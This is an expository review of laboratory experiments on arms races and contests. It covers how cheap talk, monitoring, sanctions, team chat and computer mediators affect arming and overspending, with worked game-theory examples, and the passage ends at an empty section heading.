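# Communication, monitoring and binding agreements in experimental races and arms-race games

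## How experimenters turn a race into a game

Experimental arms races are laboratory games in which people compete for money by spending, arming or taking risks. Each player can gain by competing harder than the rival, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Economists have run these games since the late 1980s to study lobbying, patent races and war. Much of the work tests whether players hold back when they can talk, see what the other has done, sign an agreement, or be fined for breaking one. In July 2026, researchers published the first laboratory race framed as a competition between AI companies.

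The usual obstacle to restraint is a commitment problem. Both sides would benefit from a bargain to hold back, but it fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. The details of the game determine how serious this problem is and how well a promise or an inspection can solve it.

### Paying people to compete

Historical data on arms races are poor. The economist Klaus Abbink notes in his survey *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict* that wars are rare, that no two differ in only one respect, and that surveys are hard to run in a war zone. In the laboratory, a researcher can change one rule, hold the others fixed and watch what people do. The subjects are mostly students, and their pay depends on their decisions, so a careless or spiteful choice costs them real money. Economists call such experiments incentivised.

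Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2012) ran a typical experiment, reported in *Overdissipation and convergence in rent-seeking experiments*. Students at the University of East Anglia took part in laboratory sessions of twelve. In each of 30 rounds, a computer sorted the twelve into groups of four, and the members of each group competed for a prize of 80 "francs", worth £2. At the end, the experimenters paid the students for five randomly chosen rounds, plus a £15 participation fee.

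They ran this contest in four treatments. In two, a lottery gave the whole prize to one player, with better odds for those who had put in more effort. In the other two, the players divided the prize in proportion to effort. The experimenters also varied whether the cost of each unit of effort stayed constant or rose steadily. Since the rest of the procedure stayed the same, they could attribute a difference in behaviour between two treatments to the rule that differed, allowing for chance. When the unit cost rose, players put in about 11 units more effort under the lottery than under sharing. When it was constant, the gap was about 3 units, too small to distinguish from chance. The same rule change thus had a large effect in one setting and perhaps none in the other, which is a reason for care with any single comparison, including the many in this literature between games with and without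 communication.

Abbink warns that the artificial setting may weaken any inference about the world outside the experiment. A treatment comparison is good evidence that a rule changed what these subjects did in this game, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be among governments or firms.

Experimenters must also decide whether players keep the same opponents throughout (partner matching) or face new ones from round to round (stranger matching). Partners can reward restraint and punish aggression in later rounds, which strangers mostly cannot do. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) used a strict form of stranger matching, in which each player met each possible opponent exactly once over ten rounds. Random rematching, as in the East Anglia contests, is looser, since two people may meet again without knowing it. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior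 in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) re-analysed pooled results from 30 studies and found no sign that partners collude and spend less in contests.

### The lottery contest

A contest is a game in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and nobody gets the spending back. Most experimenters use the lottery contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. As in a raffle, each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending.

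Take two players and a prize of 100. If one spends *x* and the other *y*, the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*) and expects to earn

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

One more unit of spending raises the player's expected winnings by 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² and costs 1, so the player should keep spending until the gain falls to 1. The rival faces the same problem, so in the solution *x* equals *y*, the condition becomes 100/(4*x*) = 1, and each spends 25. Together they spend half the value of the prize. Each wins half the time and expects a net 50 − 25 = 25. If neither had spent anything, each would still have had an even chance at the prize under the rules, and would have expected 50.

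Both players earn more if both hold back, but players who care only about their own earnings will not keep doing so. If the rival spends 1, the best reply is to spend 9, which wins nine times out of ten. The best reply to 9 is 21, and the best reply to 21 is a little under 25. The best reply to 25 is 25, so both players spending 25 is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. The total waste grows with the number of players. With *n* players and a prize *v*, each spends *v*(*n* − 1)/*n*², so four players competing for 100 spend 18.75 each, or three quarters of the prize in total.

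The game resembles arming because weapons produce nothing, they raise the chance of victory, and the stronger army may still lose. Abbink explains that theorists of war often also assume the winner takes whatever wealth the two sides have not spent on arms. Arming is then wasteful both because it uses up resources and because it shrinks the prize.

### Why people spend more than the equilibrium

Subjects typically overbid, meaning they spend more than the equilibrium for self-interested, risk-neutral players. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of the lottery contest and found statistically significant overbidding in 28. The median excess was 72 percent. Among those 28 studies the excess ranged from 10 to 256 percent, and in some the subjects lost money on average. Overbidding rises with the number of contestants, so the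 median overstates it for two-player contests. Sheremeta's estimate for two players with random rematching, each with a budget equal to the prize, is about 22 percent. In the worked example, players would then spend about 30, compared with the equilibrium of 25.

Error accounts for some of the overspending. A confused player who chooses at random within the budget will tend to overspend if the budget is large and underspend if it is small. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four and an equilibrium of 22.5. Random choice would give an average of 30 with a budget of 60, and 20 with a budget of 40; his subjects averaged 29.3 and 21.0. He concedes that a bigger budget also makes people richer, which may lead them to spend more for other reasons. Still, the two studies in his review without significant overbidding had both capped spending well below the value of the prize. Errors also reduce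 earnings fairly little. A player who spends 50 against a rival's 25 still expects to earn about 17, compared with 25 from the best choice, and the noisy feedback of winning or losing a lottery makes the loss hard to notice.

Misjudging the rival is a less likely cause of overspending, because any belief about the rival's spending other than 25 should lower a player's own. The best reply is 21 whether the rival spends 9 or 49.

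Many people also seem to want to win for its own sake. After 30 ordinary rounds, Sheremeta asked subjects to bid for a prize worth nothing, and more than 40 percent of them paid to compete for it. Those who bid more for the worthless prize had also tended to bid more when the prize was money. Some may have been confused, or may have thought the experimenter expected a bid, so the 40 percent figure probably overstates how many simply wanted to win. A related explanation is that people care about finishing ahead of others. Either motive would make a truce harder to reach than if players cared only about money, because a player who agrees not to compete gives up a pleasure that isn't included in the payoffs.

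Other explanations of overbidding fit less well. Dislike of risk and dislike of losses should both lower spending. People overrate small probabilities, which could explain overbidding when there are many contestants, but with two contestants the same bias implies spending below the equilibrium. More recent work adds slow learning, impulsiveness and differences in cognitive ability, according to Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) in *Experimental Research on Contests*. Overbidding is a strong regularity in lottery contests, but not in every kind of contest. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that it does not reliably appear in two-player all-pay auctions, where the higher spender wins for certain. Durham and colleagues (1998) ran the first experiment that economists presented as a study of conflict. Their subjects divided their wealth between production and fighting and, by Abbink's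 account, spent somewhat less on fighting than the equilibrium.

This gives two benchmarks for testing a remedy. In the two-player example, a fall in spending from 30 to 25 may mean only that the players have come to understand the game. Sheremeta reports that people spend less when they have earned their budget beforehand or receive it in small portions, and neither change involves an agreement with the rival. If spending falls below 25, however, each player is passing up money they could have made.

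### To arm or not to arm

Many experiments reduce the race to a single choice. The payoffs below come from Duffy and Feltovich, who gave the choices neutral labels and made each point a 1 percent chance of winning a dollar. Read as decisions about arming, with the row player's points first, their prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival does not arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
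| **Do not arm** | 70, 70 | 10, 80 |
| **Arm** | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

Arming pays better whatever the rival does: 80 against 70 if the rival is unarmed, 40 against 10 if not. Two players who reason this way get 40 each and forgo 70. In their stag hunt the temptation is gone and only the danger remains:

| Stag hunt | Rival does not arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Do not arm** | 70, 70 | 10, 55 |
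| **Arm** | 55, 10 | 55, 55 |

Each player now does best by matching what they expect the other to do, so mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria. Mutual restraint is the better outcome, but arming guarantees 55, so going unarmed is worthwhile only if the rival is at least three-quarters likely to do the same. The game is called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable of hunters who eat well if they cooperate to trap a stag. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis's classic article on international politics, applies it to states that are satisfied with the status quo but still cannot secure their common interest, because no authority above them makes and enforces law.

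It is an open question in most cases which table describes a real arms race, and small changes in the stakes can move a race from one to the other. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) builds both games from three quantities: the cost of arming, the gain from being armed against an unarmed rival, and the loss from being unarmed against an armed one. Suppose the gain is 2 and the loss is 10. If arming costs 5, a player does better by staying unarmed against an unarmed rival (0 versus 2 − 5 = −3) and by arming against an armed one (−5 versus −10), which makes the game a stag hunt. If arming costs 1 and the gain and loss stay the same, arming is better in both cases (1 versus 0, and −1 versus −10), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

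Whether a player can believe a rival's promise depends on whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player says "I will not arm", and the rival believes it and stays unarmed. In the stag hunt, the speaker earns 70 by keeping the promise and 55 by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the speaker earns 70 by keeping it and 80 by breaking it, so a rival who thinks this through has no reason to believe the promise. Game theorists call a promise self-committing if the speaker will want to keep it when the other side believes it, as in the stag hunt.

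A harder condition concerns the speaker's motive. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, suggest that listeners judge a statement by asking why the speaker would want them to believe it. A promise is most credible when only a speaker who means it would want the other side to act on it. The stag hunt in the table barely meets this test, because an armed player gets 55 whether or not the rival is deceived. The version with costs of 5 fails it, because an armed player loses 3 if the rival is unarmed and 5 if the rival is armed, so even a player who intends to arm wants to seem peaceful. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that in such a stag hunt an agreement to cooperate gives the players no information about what either will do. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this conjecture experimentally. Arms races seem more likely to have payoffs of Aumann's kind, so evidence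 that talk works in the first game does not settle whether it works in arms races.

### The devices and the yardsticks

The devices that experimenters add to these games act on different parts of the problem. Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send and do not bind the sender. It does not change the payoffs in the tables, so it can work only by changing what players expect of each other or how they feel about breaking their word. Its forms range from a single preset message to open conversation. *Communication in Games*, Agranov's review of such experiments, measures its effect by comparing treatments that are identical except for the talk. If the players use talk to agree on a plan that the rules let either player abandon without penalty, they have a non-binding agreement.

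Monitoring is any arrangement that lets a player learn, exactly or with error, what a rival has done. It becomes verification when its purpose is to check whether the rival has kept a promise. Monitoring also leaves the payoffs unchanged. It helps a player who can still respond, or who can use a rival's past conduct to forecast the next move. Some of Duffy and Feltovich's subjects could use it only to forecast. Before choosing, they saw what their current opponent had done to someone else in the previous round.

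Under a binding agreement, the rules of the game enforce the terms, so players cannot cheat. The remaining difficulty is getting both sides to sign. A sanction lets players cheat but penalizes them for it. Suppose a player loses 20 points for arming after both have promised not to. In the prisoner's dilemma above, arming against an unarmed rival now earns 60, less than the 70 for restraint. Against a rival who arms, however, arming still earns 20, while restraint earns 10. The fine has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which players keep the agreement if they trust each other to. A fine above 30 points makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. All this assumes that cheating is detected, which is why sanctions are so often combined with verification.

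When the same two players expect to meet again, each has a reason to hold back, because if one arms in this round, the other may arm in later ones. Experimenters often set a continuation probability, the chance that the game goes on for another round, so that players don't know which round will be the last.

Researchers judge these devices by several outcomes: how much the players spend or how often they arm, how often they attack in games that have a separate attack decision, and how much they earn between them. In a plain lottery contest, the players' spending comes off a fixed prize, so the more they spend, the less they earn between them. The link is looser in other games. In the contests that Chowdhury and colleagues ran, the equilibrium effort was 15 under both cost rules, but 15 units cost 15 francs under one and 7.5 under the other, so equal effort left players with very different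 earnings. An agreement that disarmed one side faster than the other could lower total spending and still lead to an attack.

Duffy and Feltovich studied a third game, chicken, in which arming is the best reply to an unarmed rival and the worst reply to an armed one. They found that letting players see an opponent's previous move raised earnings but did not help players settle into a stable pattern. The share of peaceful choices rose from 54 to 63 percent, and joint earnings, on a scale from 0 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Players reached an equilibrium, with exactly one of them armed, 44 percent of the time with the information and 48 percent without it.

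## Cheap talk between two rivals deciding whether to arm

In a stag hunt, two rivals can both stay unarmed if each trusts the other to do so. Trust is harder when neither knows the other's payoffs, because the other may be someone who would arm in any case. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found that a tiny chance of meeting such a rival can lead every player to arm, but that players can avoid most of the arming if they first exchange messages that don't directly affect their payoffs.

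### How fear spreads from a few players to everyone

Two players decide at the same time whether to arm. Their payoffs have the same three parts as in *The Hobbesian Trap*: the cost of arming (*c*), the gain from being armed against an unarmed rival (*µ*), and the loss from being unarmed against an armed one (*d*). Both players know *d* and *µ*. Each knows their own cost but doesn't know the rival's, beyond how costs vary among players in general. The cost includes money and anything else that makes a leader more or less willing to arm, such as pressure from supporters or the value of other projects.

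Suppose a player thinks the rival will arm with probability *p*. Arming yields (1 − *p*)*µ* − *c* on average and staying unarmed yields −*pd*, so the player should arm if

*c* < (1 − *p*)*µ* + *pd*.

Players whose cost of arming is below *µ* arm whatever the rival does. If all costs are below *d*, every other player wants to match the rival's choice.

For example, if the loss is 10, the gain is 0.03, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8, fewer than 4 players in 1,000 have a cost below 0.03. They will certainly arm, so *p* is at least 0.00375, which raises the right-hand side of the condition from 0.03 to about 0.067. Players with costs up to 0.067 therefore arm too, bringing the total to about 8 in 1,000. That raises *p* again, and the total grows to 14 in 1,000, then 22, until it includes everyone after nineteen such steps. In the only equilibrium, both players arm for certain, although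 more than 99 percent of players would prefer to stay unarmed against an unarmed rival.

The chain continues until every player arms if the distribution of costs meets what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. For every cost *c*, the share of players with costs no higher than *c*, multiplied by *d*, must be at least *c*. Each player then prefers to arm when they expect everyone with a lower cost to arm. An even spread of costs always meets the condition. The chain breaks if players with low costs are so rare that the player with the next higher cost can ignore them. It also cannot start if one player's cost is public, so the fear depends on neither side knowing the other's cost.

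### Who says Hawk and who says Dove

Suppose each player can send a message before choosing whether to arm. Whatever their costs, all players want their rival to stay unarmed. If they all send the most reassuring message available, nobody learns anything and the chain runs as before. Having the more aggressive players admit it while the rest say they are peaceful doesn't help either, because the admission would prompt the rival to arm in self-defence, and aggressive players would do better to pose as peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that when a single cut-off separates players who say "Hawk" from those who say "Dove", both players always arm.

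In the equilibrium that works, the "very tough" players, who have the lowest costs and include everyone who always arms, say Dove. The "fairly tough", whose costs are slightly higher, say Hawk. The "normal" players, whose costs are higher still and who are the great majority when *µ* is small, say Dove.

| Messages | Senders | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk, Hawk | Two fairly tough players | Neither arms |
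| Hawk, Dove | A fairly tough player and anyone else | Both arm |
| Dove, Dove | Two normal players | Neither arms |
| Dove, Dove | A normal and a very tough player | Only the very tough player arms |
| Dove, Dove | Two very tough players | Both arm |

Two players who both say Hawk end up at peace. The players who always arm never say Hawk, so anyone who says it prefers to match the rival, and two such players can safely choose not to arm.

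No player gains by switching messages. Very tough players want as many unarmed rivals as possible, so they say Dove, as normal players do. A normal player who said Hawk would end up in an arms race with nearly everyone. Fairly tough players care most about not being unarmed against an armed rival. If they said Dove and stayed unarmed, they would risk meeting a very tough rival, and if they said Dove and armed, they would pay for weapons against every rival. By saying Hawk, they learn for certain what the rival will do.

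Normal players can trust a Dove, even though some Doves are lying, because the fairly tough have left the group. Fear had spread from the very tough to normal players through the fairly tough, whose costs of arming are just above those of the very tough. Without them, a gap in the distribution of costs stops the fear from spreading.

With the numbers used above, Baliga and Sjöström's equations imply that about 10 percent of players are very tough, 3 percent are fairly tough and 87 percent are normal. When two players meet at random, both stay unarmed 76 percent of the time, only one arms 17 percent of the time, and both arm 7 percent of the time. Without messages, both would always arm. The chance that anyone arms shrinks towards zero as *µ* does.

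Players who always arm have no reason to reveal this, so any equilibrium with some peace also leaves some peaceful players unarmed against an armed rival. Baliga and Sjöström's historical example is the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British. Hitler signed it without intending to respect it.

In the model, talk can help but is not guaranteed to. There is always another equilibrium in which players ignore the messages and arm, and there is a second informative equilibrium in which peace prevails only about half the time. Experiments are needed to find out which equilibrium people would actually play.

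### A test with 160 students

In *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, Khan (2017) tested a simplified version on 160 students. Each student made one decision, against one anonymous partner. The loss from being unarmed against an armed rival was 11 points, and the gain from arming alone was 5. Arming cost 3 points for 10% of the students, 5.1 for 40%, and either 8 or 9, depending on the treatment, for the other 50%. The students knew these shares but not their partner's cost. They chose between X and Y on a screen, without being told that X stood for building weapons. Khan added 14 points to every payoff to keep them positive, and paid 50 pence a point.

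The chain of fear has only two links here:

- Students with a cost of 3 always arm, because 3 is less than the gain of 5.
- Students with a cost of 5.1 know that at least a tenth of rivals will arm. Arming gives them 0.9 × 5 − 5.1 = −0.6 on average, and staying unarmed gives 0.1 × (−11) = −1.1. They should arm too.
- The rest now expect half of all rivals to arm. Staying unarmed gives them −5.5. Arming gives −6.5 if their cost is 9, so the chain stops. If their cost is 8, arming gives exactly −5.5.

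Khan intended the version with a cost of 8 to be the one in which fear leads everyone to arm, but at the last step of that reasoning, a student with a cost of 8 expects the same payoff from arming as from not arming. A very careful student might have seen a slight advantage in arming. The instructions described a session of 20 people, ten of them with the two lower costs, so a student with a cost of 8 faced ten likely armers among the other 19. With those odds, the expected payoff from arming is higher by 0.16 points, or 8 pence.

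In half the treatments, partners could first type whatever they liked to each other for three minutes, short of identifying themselves or making threats. Forty students took part in each treatment, and these are the numbers who armed:

| Highest arming cost | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (the chain should stop halfway) | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| 8 (the chain should reach everyone) | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

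The condition meant to set off the spiral had no significant effect. If it made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 22 and 26 would turn up by chance about 36 percent of the time. Khan suggests that students did not reason through enough layers of what others believe about others. A simpler explanation is that the students whose behaviour should have changed had at most 8 pence at stake. Everyone arming is also an equilibrium when the highest cost is 9, so the theory is consistent with no difference between the two versions. With 40 people in each, the experiment could detect only a large difference. It is therefore weak evidence on whether fear spreads in the way Baliga and Sjöström describe. Students who expected their partner to arm were much more likely to arm themselves, which fits the idea. But Khan asked about expectations after the choice, so some students may have been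 justifying what they had just done.

The effect of chat is far too large to be chance. In the version with a cost of 8, both partners armed in nine of the 20 pairs without chat, which leaves eight pairs with one armed player and only three with none. With chat, no pair had two armed players, three had one, and 17 had none. (Khan's text gives larger numbers of peaceful "groups", but these are counts of individuals, and a few sentences in the thesis reverse the direction of the effect. The tables are consistent.)

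This is more restraint than self-interest can explain. Each treatment had four students with a cost of 3, who earned more by arming whatever their partner did. Only three students armed in each chat treatment, so at least one of those four gave up the extra money each time. Students with a cost of 5.1 could expect to earn more by staying unarmed only if they were more than 98 percent sure that their partner would too. Since 7.5 percent of the students who had chatted armed, arming would have earned this group about a third of a point more on average. Yet in each chat treatment, at least 17 of the 20 students with the two lower costs stayed unarmed. Either they trusted their partners more than the odds justified, or they cared about keeping their word or about their partner's earnings. A student with a cost of 3 gave up only £1 by not arming against an unarmed partner, and more of them might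 have armed for a larger sum.

The chat did not work by sorting players into hawks and doves either. That equilibrium requires a small gain from arming alone, and Khan's gain of 5 is too big. A student with a cost of 5.1 would expect −3.06 from saying Hawk but −2.60 from saying Dove and then arming, so the middle group would lie and the equilibrium would collapse. Khan does not report what the students wrote, but they may have told each other their costs. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) found that people were truthful about their private payoffs roughly 80 percent of the time, though in a game where the players disagree about which joint outcome is better and neither is deciding whether to arm. Honesty about costs alone would not have produced Khan's result, because a student who admitted to a cost of 3 would have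 given the partner a reason to arm. It seems more likely that the students promised each other restraint and that nearly all kept the promise.

### Aumann's objection

By Aumann's argument, such promises should be worthless. He made it in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), with a game that looks like this when the choices are labelled as arming:

| Aumann's game | Rival does not arm | Rival arms |
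|---|---|---|
| **Do not arm** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Arm** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose the players agree to stay unarmed. Each player wants the rival to believe the promise and stay unarmed, whether or not the player means to keep it. An unarmed rival raises a player's payoff from 0 to 9 if the player stays unarmed, and from 7 to 8 if the player arms. A rival who was worried before hearing the promise should therefore be just as worried afterwards. The players in Baliga and Sjöström's model face the same problem, because they all want an unarmed rival.

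The economist Joseph Farrell replied that it matters whether players choose their action before or after they talk. If they choose first, he found Aumann's argument compelling. If they talk first, a player who expects the rival to believe the promise does best by keeping it, since keeping it yields 9 and breaking it yields 8. Both positions are logically consistent, and which one describes people better depends on what they believe about each other.

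Charness tested both positions with students in Barcelona, who changed partners within groups of six over ten rounds. One player in each pair ticked a written statement of what they intended to play, and the other read it before choosing. He used three sets of payoffs like Aumann's. To make cooperating worthwhile, a player needed to be seven-eighths sure of the partner in the riskiest set and two-thirds sure in the safest. Both players cooperated 16 percent of the time without messages and 86 percent of the time with them, and the level of risk made no clear difference when there was a message. When senders had to commit to their action before writing the message, mutual cooperation fell to 38 percent. Results varied widely among the groups, with two cooperating almost throughout and two almost stopping. Farrell was therefore right that the order of message and action matters, even though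 it doesn't change the payoffs.

An experiment in Manchester gave Aumann's argument much more support. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, a 1997 working paper published in a journal in 2001, Clark, Kay and Sefton compared two stag hunts that differ only in the payoffs for the choice that corresponds to arming. In both, mutual restraint pays 1,000 each, and staying unarmed against an armed rival pays nothing. In one game, arming pays 800 whatever the rival does, so a player who intends to arm has no reason to lie about it. In the other, arming pays 900 against an unarmed rival and 700 against an armed one, so Aumann's objection applies. Players announced their intentions simultaneously by computer and met a new opponent in each of ten rounds.

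| Result | Arming always pays 800 | Arming pays 900 or 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stayed unarmed, no messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both stayed unarmed, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Only one armed, no messages | 30% | 27% |
| Only one armed, with messages | 13.5% | 47% |
| Both kept a mutual promise of restraint | 137 of 148 times | 32 of 130 times |

Players promised restraint 86 percent of the time in one game and 81 percent in the other. In the game that gave them a reason to lie, they kept a mutual promise only a quarter of the time. Given how others behaved there, the most profitable strategy was to promise restraint and then arm. Messages did raise the rate of mutual restraint somewhat, so Aumann's claim that they convey nothing is too strong. But they also made it much more common for one player to arm alone, which is the worst outcome for the player who kept the promise and would be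 missed by counting only how many players disarmed.

The payoffs do not explain the difference between Barcelona and Manchester. When Charness ran further sessions with the payoffs from the Manchester game that tempts players to lie, both players cooperated 84 percent of the time. He suggests several possible reasons for the different results: players may take written messages more seriously than computer messages, the students may have had different expectations of each other, and a single message is easier to interpret than two sent at the same time. Agranov's review of stag hunts, which includes both experiments, also finds that one-way messages are highly effective overall, while two-way messages have less consistent effects. But in an earlier experiment with payoffs that gave players no reason to lie, both players cooperated 53 percent of the time with one-way messages and 90 percent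 with two-way messages. Simultaneous promises seem to work well only when they are credible.

Agranov reports that communication helps much less when only one of the two players gains from reaching the better outcome. This could happen in an arms race if one country or company were content with the present level of arming. The tests above all gave the two players either identical payoffs or an equal chance of each set of payoffs.

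### When arming always pays

In a stag hunt, a believable message removes the fear that makes players arm. Reassurance does not prevent arming in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player does better by arming even when the rival is certain to stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström therefore limit their result to games in which players who always arm are rare. They add that the result does not apply to decisions to start a war if striking first brings a large advantage, because that advantage turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

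Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether students had cooperated only because they felt bound by a written statement. He kept the 90 points for mutual cooperation but raised the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 80 to 120. Senders still promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time. They kept only 7 of those 71 promises, and both players cooperated in only 2 of 90 games, so written statements alone did not bind the students.

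However, Charness's subjects could send only a single statement, by ticking it. He cites a 1977 experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee in which personal conversation produced much more cooperation in a dilemma where each player always did better by defecting. Khan's few students with a cost of 3 were in a similar position, and some of them chose not to arm after three minutes of chat.

Khan's result is hard to reconcile with the one from Manchester. In both experiments the players could speak at the same time and had a reason to lie, yet the Manchester students broke most of their mutual promises and Khan's students hardly ever armed. People may feel more bound by what they say in free conversation than by a preset message. Experience may also matter, because the Manchester students played ten rounds and could become wary after broken promises, whereas Khan's played only once. Khan proposes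 further tests with repeated rounds and with preset messages, which would help separate the two explanations.

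## Who talks to whom, and what they say

In the experiments described so far, each side was a single person who could talk only to the rival. But governments and firms are groups whose members talk mostly to one another. Conversation within a group can make a contest more wasteful, because teammates often agree to compete harder.

### Talk among teammates

Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015), in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, set teams of three Purdue University students against each other. In each of 30 rounds, every student received 60 francs and chose how many to spend on effort. Each member of the winning team got a prize of 60 francs. A team's chance of winning was its share of the two teams' total effort, as in a lottery contest, but a team's effort was only the amount spent by its lowest-spending member. Economists call this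 a weakest-link contest. It resembles a research project that fails if any one part fails.

Under this rule, a student who spends more than the lowest spender on the team wastes the difference. If everyone on a team expects the others to spend 8, nobody gains by spending 9. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone on both teams to spend the same amount, anywhere from 0 to 15. If everyone spends 0, each student has an even chance of the prize and expects to earn 30 francs, compared with only 15 francs if everyone spends 15. But a team that acts as a single player will raise its spending whenever that increases its expected earnings, and two such teams end up at 15. Teammates who cannot coordinate may therefore be better off, provided that the other team cannot coordinate either.

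Some teams could chat among themselves for a minute before each round. Each condition had eight pairs of teams, and each team played the same opponent throughout.

| Who could chat | Average effort per student | Expected earnings per student |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 11.2 | 18.8 |
| Only one team: its members | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Only one team: their opponents | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| Both teams | 20.1 | 9.9 |

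When both teams could chat, the students matched their teammates' efforts more closely, but they spent almost twice as much as students who could not chat and earned about half as much. They also spent a third more than the equilibrium for two unified teams. When only one team could chat, its opponents did worse than teams in the contest without chat, and the difference was statistically significant. The chatting team did better, but not by a statistically significant amount.

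Two coders read the chats. When both teams could chat, students urged each other to compete harder in 33 percent of conversations and to hold back in 23 percent. One student who favored competing harder told teammates that they might earn 10 francs less but would improve their chances of winning. Efforts were higher after messages urging competition and lower after messages urging restraint, but the messages may not have caused this, since students who already wanted to spend more may have said so.

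In further sessions, Cason and colleagues let teams vote on whether to open a chat channel. The first vote came after ten silent rounds and applied to the next ten, and a team's channel opened only if all three members voted for it. Of the 72 students, 65 voted to open one, and 68 did so in a second vote ten rounds later. In theory, the choice resembles a prisoner's dilemma. If two silent teams each spend 8, every student expects 22 francs. If only one team opens a channel, it can coordinate on spending 14, so its members expect 24 francs each and their opponents about 14 francs. If both teams open one, every student expects 15 francs.

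When the other team could chat, students earned 9.9 francs with a chat of their own and 12.0 without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Money alone therefore does not explain the nearly unanimous votes to open a channel. The students may have enjoyed talking, or wanted to win or to finish ahead of the other team. Only one of the 17 teams that opened a channel in the first vote gave it up in the second. Its members had raised their effort from about 9 to about 28 but had won only four rounds in ten.

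Chat does not always raise effort, however. *Effect of communication in heterogeneous group contests* covers contests in which one group had a lower cost of effort or valued the prize more than the other. Chat improved coordination and raised effort when the groups had complete information. When information was incomplete, chat lowered effort, especially in the advantaged groups, and reduced overbidding. Less money was wasted, and the weaker groups presumably benefited from better odds. But the paper suggests that uncertainty and poor coordination explain the drop in effort, so it may reflect confusion more than restraint.

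### Talk across the divide

Talk between rival teams has the opposite effect. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012), in *Communication and Efficiency in Competitive Coordination Games*, used the same kind of weakest-link contest and found that talk within teams lowered payoffs, while talk between teams made competition less destructive and raised payoffs for both sides.

*Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015), a review of such experiments, reports similar results for contests in which a team's effort is the sum of its members' efforts. Each member is tempted to contribute little and rely on the others, yet teams have spent up to five times the equilibrium amount. When members could punish teammates who contributed too little, spending reached as much as nine times the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta concludes that most measures that help teammates cooperate also intensify the competition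 between teams.

A team's spending also depends on the incentives of the person who speaks for it. In an experiment by Gerald Eisenkopf that Sheremeta describes, leaders recommended how much their group should spend. Members spent the most when their leader profited from high spending and the least when their leader profited from low spending. A leader who gains from high spending can therefore push members into spending that costs them money. Members followed the advice more closely when the leader's pay was fixed.

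### Why a mediator should help

Rivals who talk may lie about their strength. In theory, a neutral mediator who hears each side in confidence should make peace more likely, even without money, power or information of its own. The game theorist Roger Myerson proposed this idea, and Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested it in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*.

In one game, two players divide a resource, and each privately knows whether they are strong or weak. If they fail to agree, they fight, which destroys part of the resource. A strong player takes all of what remains when fighting a weak one, and two players of equal strength split it. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a fight shrinks it to 70, and half of all players are strong. A strong player who doesn't know the rival's strength expects 52.5 from fighting, the average of 70 and 35, and so turns down an equal split, which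 gives only 50.

When players talk directly and send honest messages, they can keep the peace in at most 80 percent of all meetings, and even that requires a coin toss or similar device that both can see. If a weak player admits to being weak, a strong rival will insist on 70. Two strong players could split evenly, but if they always did, weak players would gain by claiming to be strong. To prevent this, two players who both claim to be strong have to fight 80 percent of the time.

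A mediator can do better by concealing part of what it learns. In this example, the most peaceful plan is as follows:

- If both players report weakness, recommend 50 each.
- If one reports strength and the other weakness, recommend 70 and 30 in five cases out of eight, and 50 each in the other three.
- If both report strength, recommend 50 each half the time, and otherwise refuse to mediate, so that they fight.

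A strong player who receives the recommendation of 50 each cannot tell whether the rival is also strong. The odds are four to three that the rival is strong, which makes fighting worth exactly 50, so the player has no reason to refuse. Peace now holds 87.5 percent of the time.

### Why the mediator did not help

In the experiment, the mediator was a computer, and the subjects knew its plan. They were significantly more truthful with the computer than with each other, and especially more willing to admit weakness. Yet peace was no more frequent than when they communicated directly.

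In this example, the plan breaks down easily. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, a strong player who is offered 50 should suspect that the rival may be one of them. Fighting is then worth slightly more than 50, so the best response is to reject the offer. Weak players also lose nothing by lying, since they expect 43.75 either way. Casella and colleagues found that their subjects did not choose at random and that their departures from the best choices cost them little money. Subjects rejected fewer recommendations than the theory predicts when some players lie, but enough to cancel the mediator's advantage.

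The plan also gives all the gains from peace to weak players. They expect 43.75 under it, compared with 17.5 if every meeting ended in a fight, while strong players expect 52.5 in both cases. Peace still depends on the strong players' consent, so a more robust plan would probably have to pay them something.

A mediator may help even less when rivals hide something other than their strength. Casella and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Fey and Ramsay that a mediator cannot improve on direct talk in a similar game where each side's only private information is its own cost of fighting. The rivals in Baliga and Sjöström's model also hide their own costs, but they are deciding whether to arm rather than bargaining over a resource.

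### Outsiders who take sides

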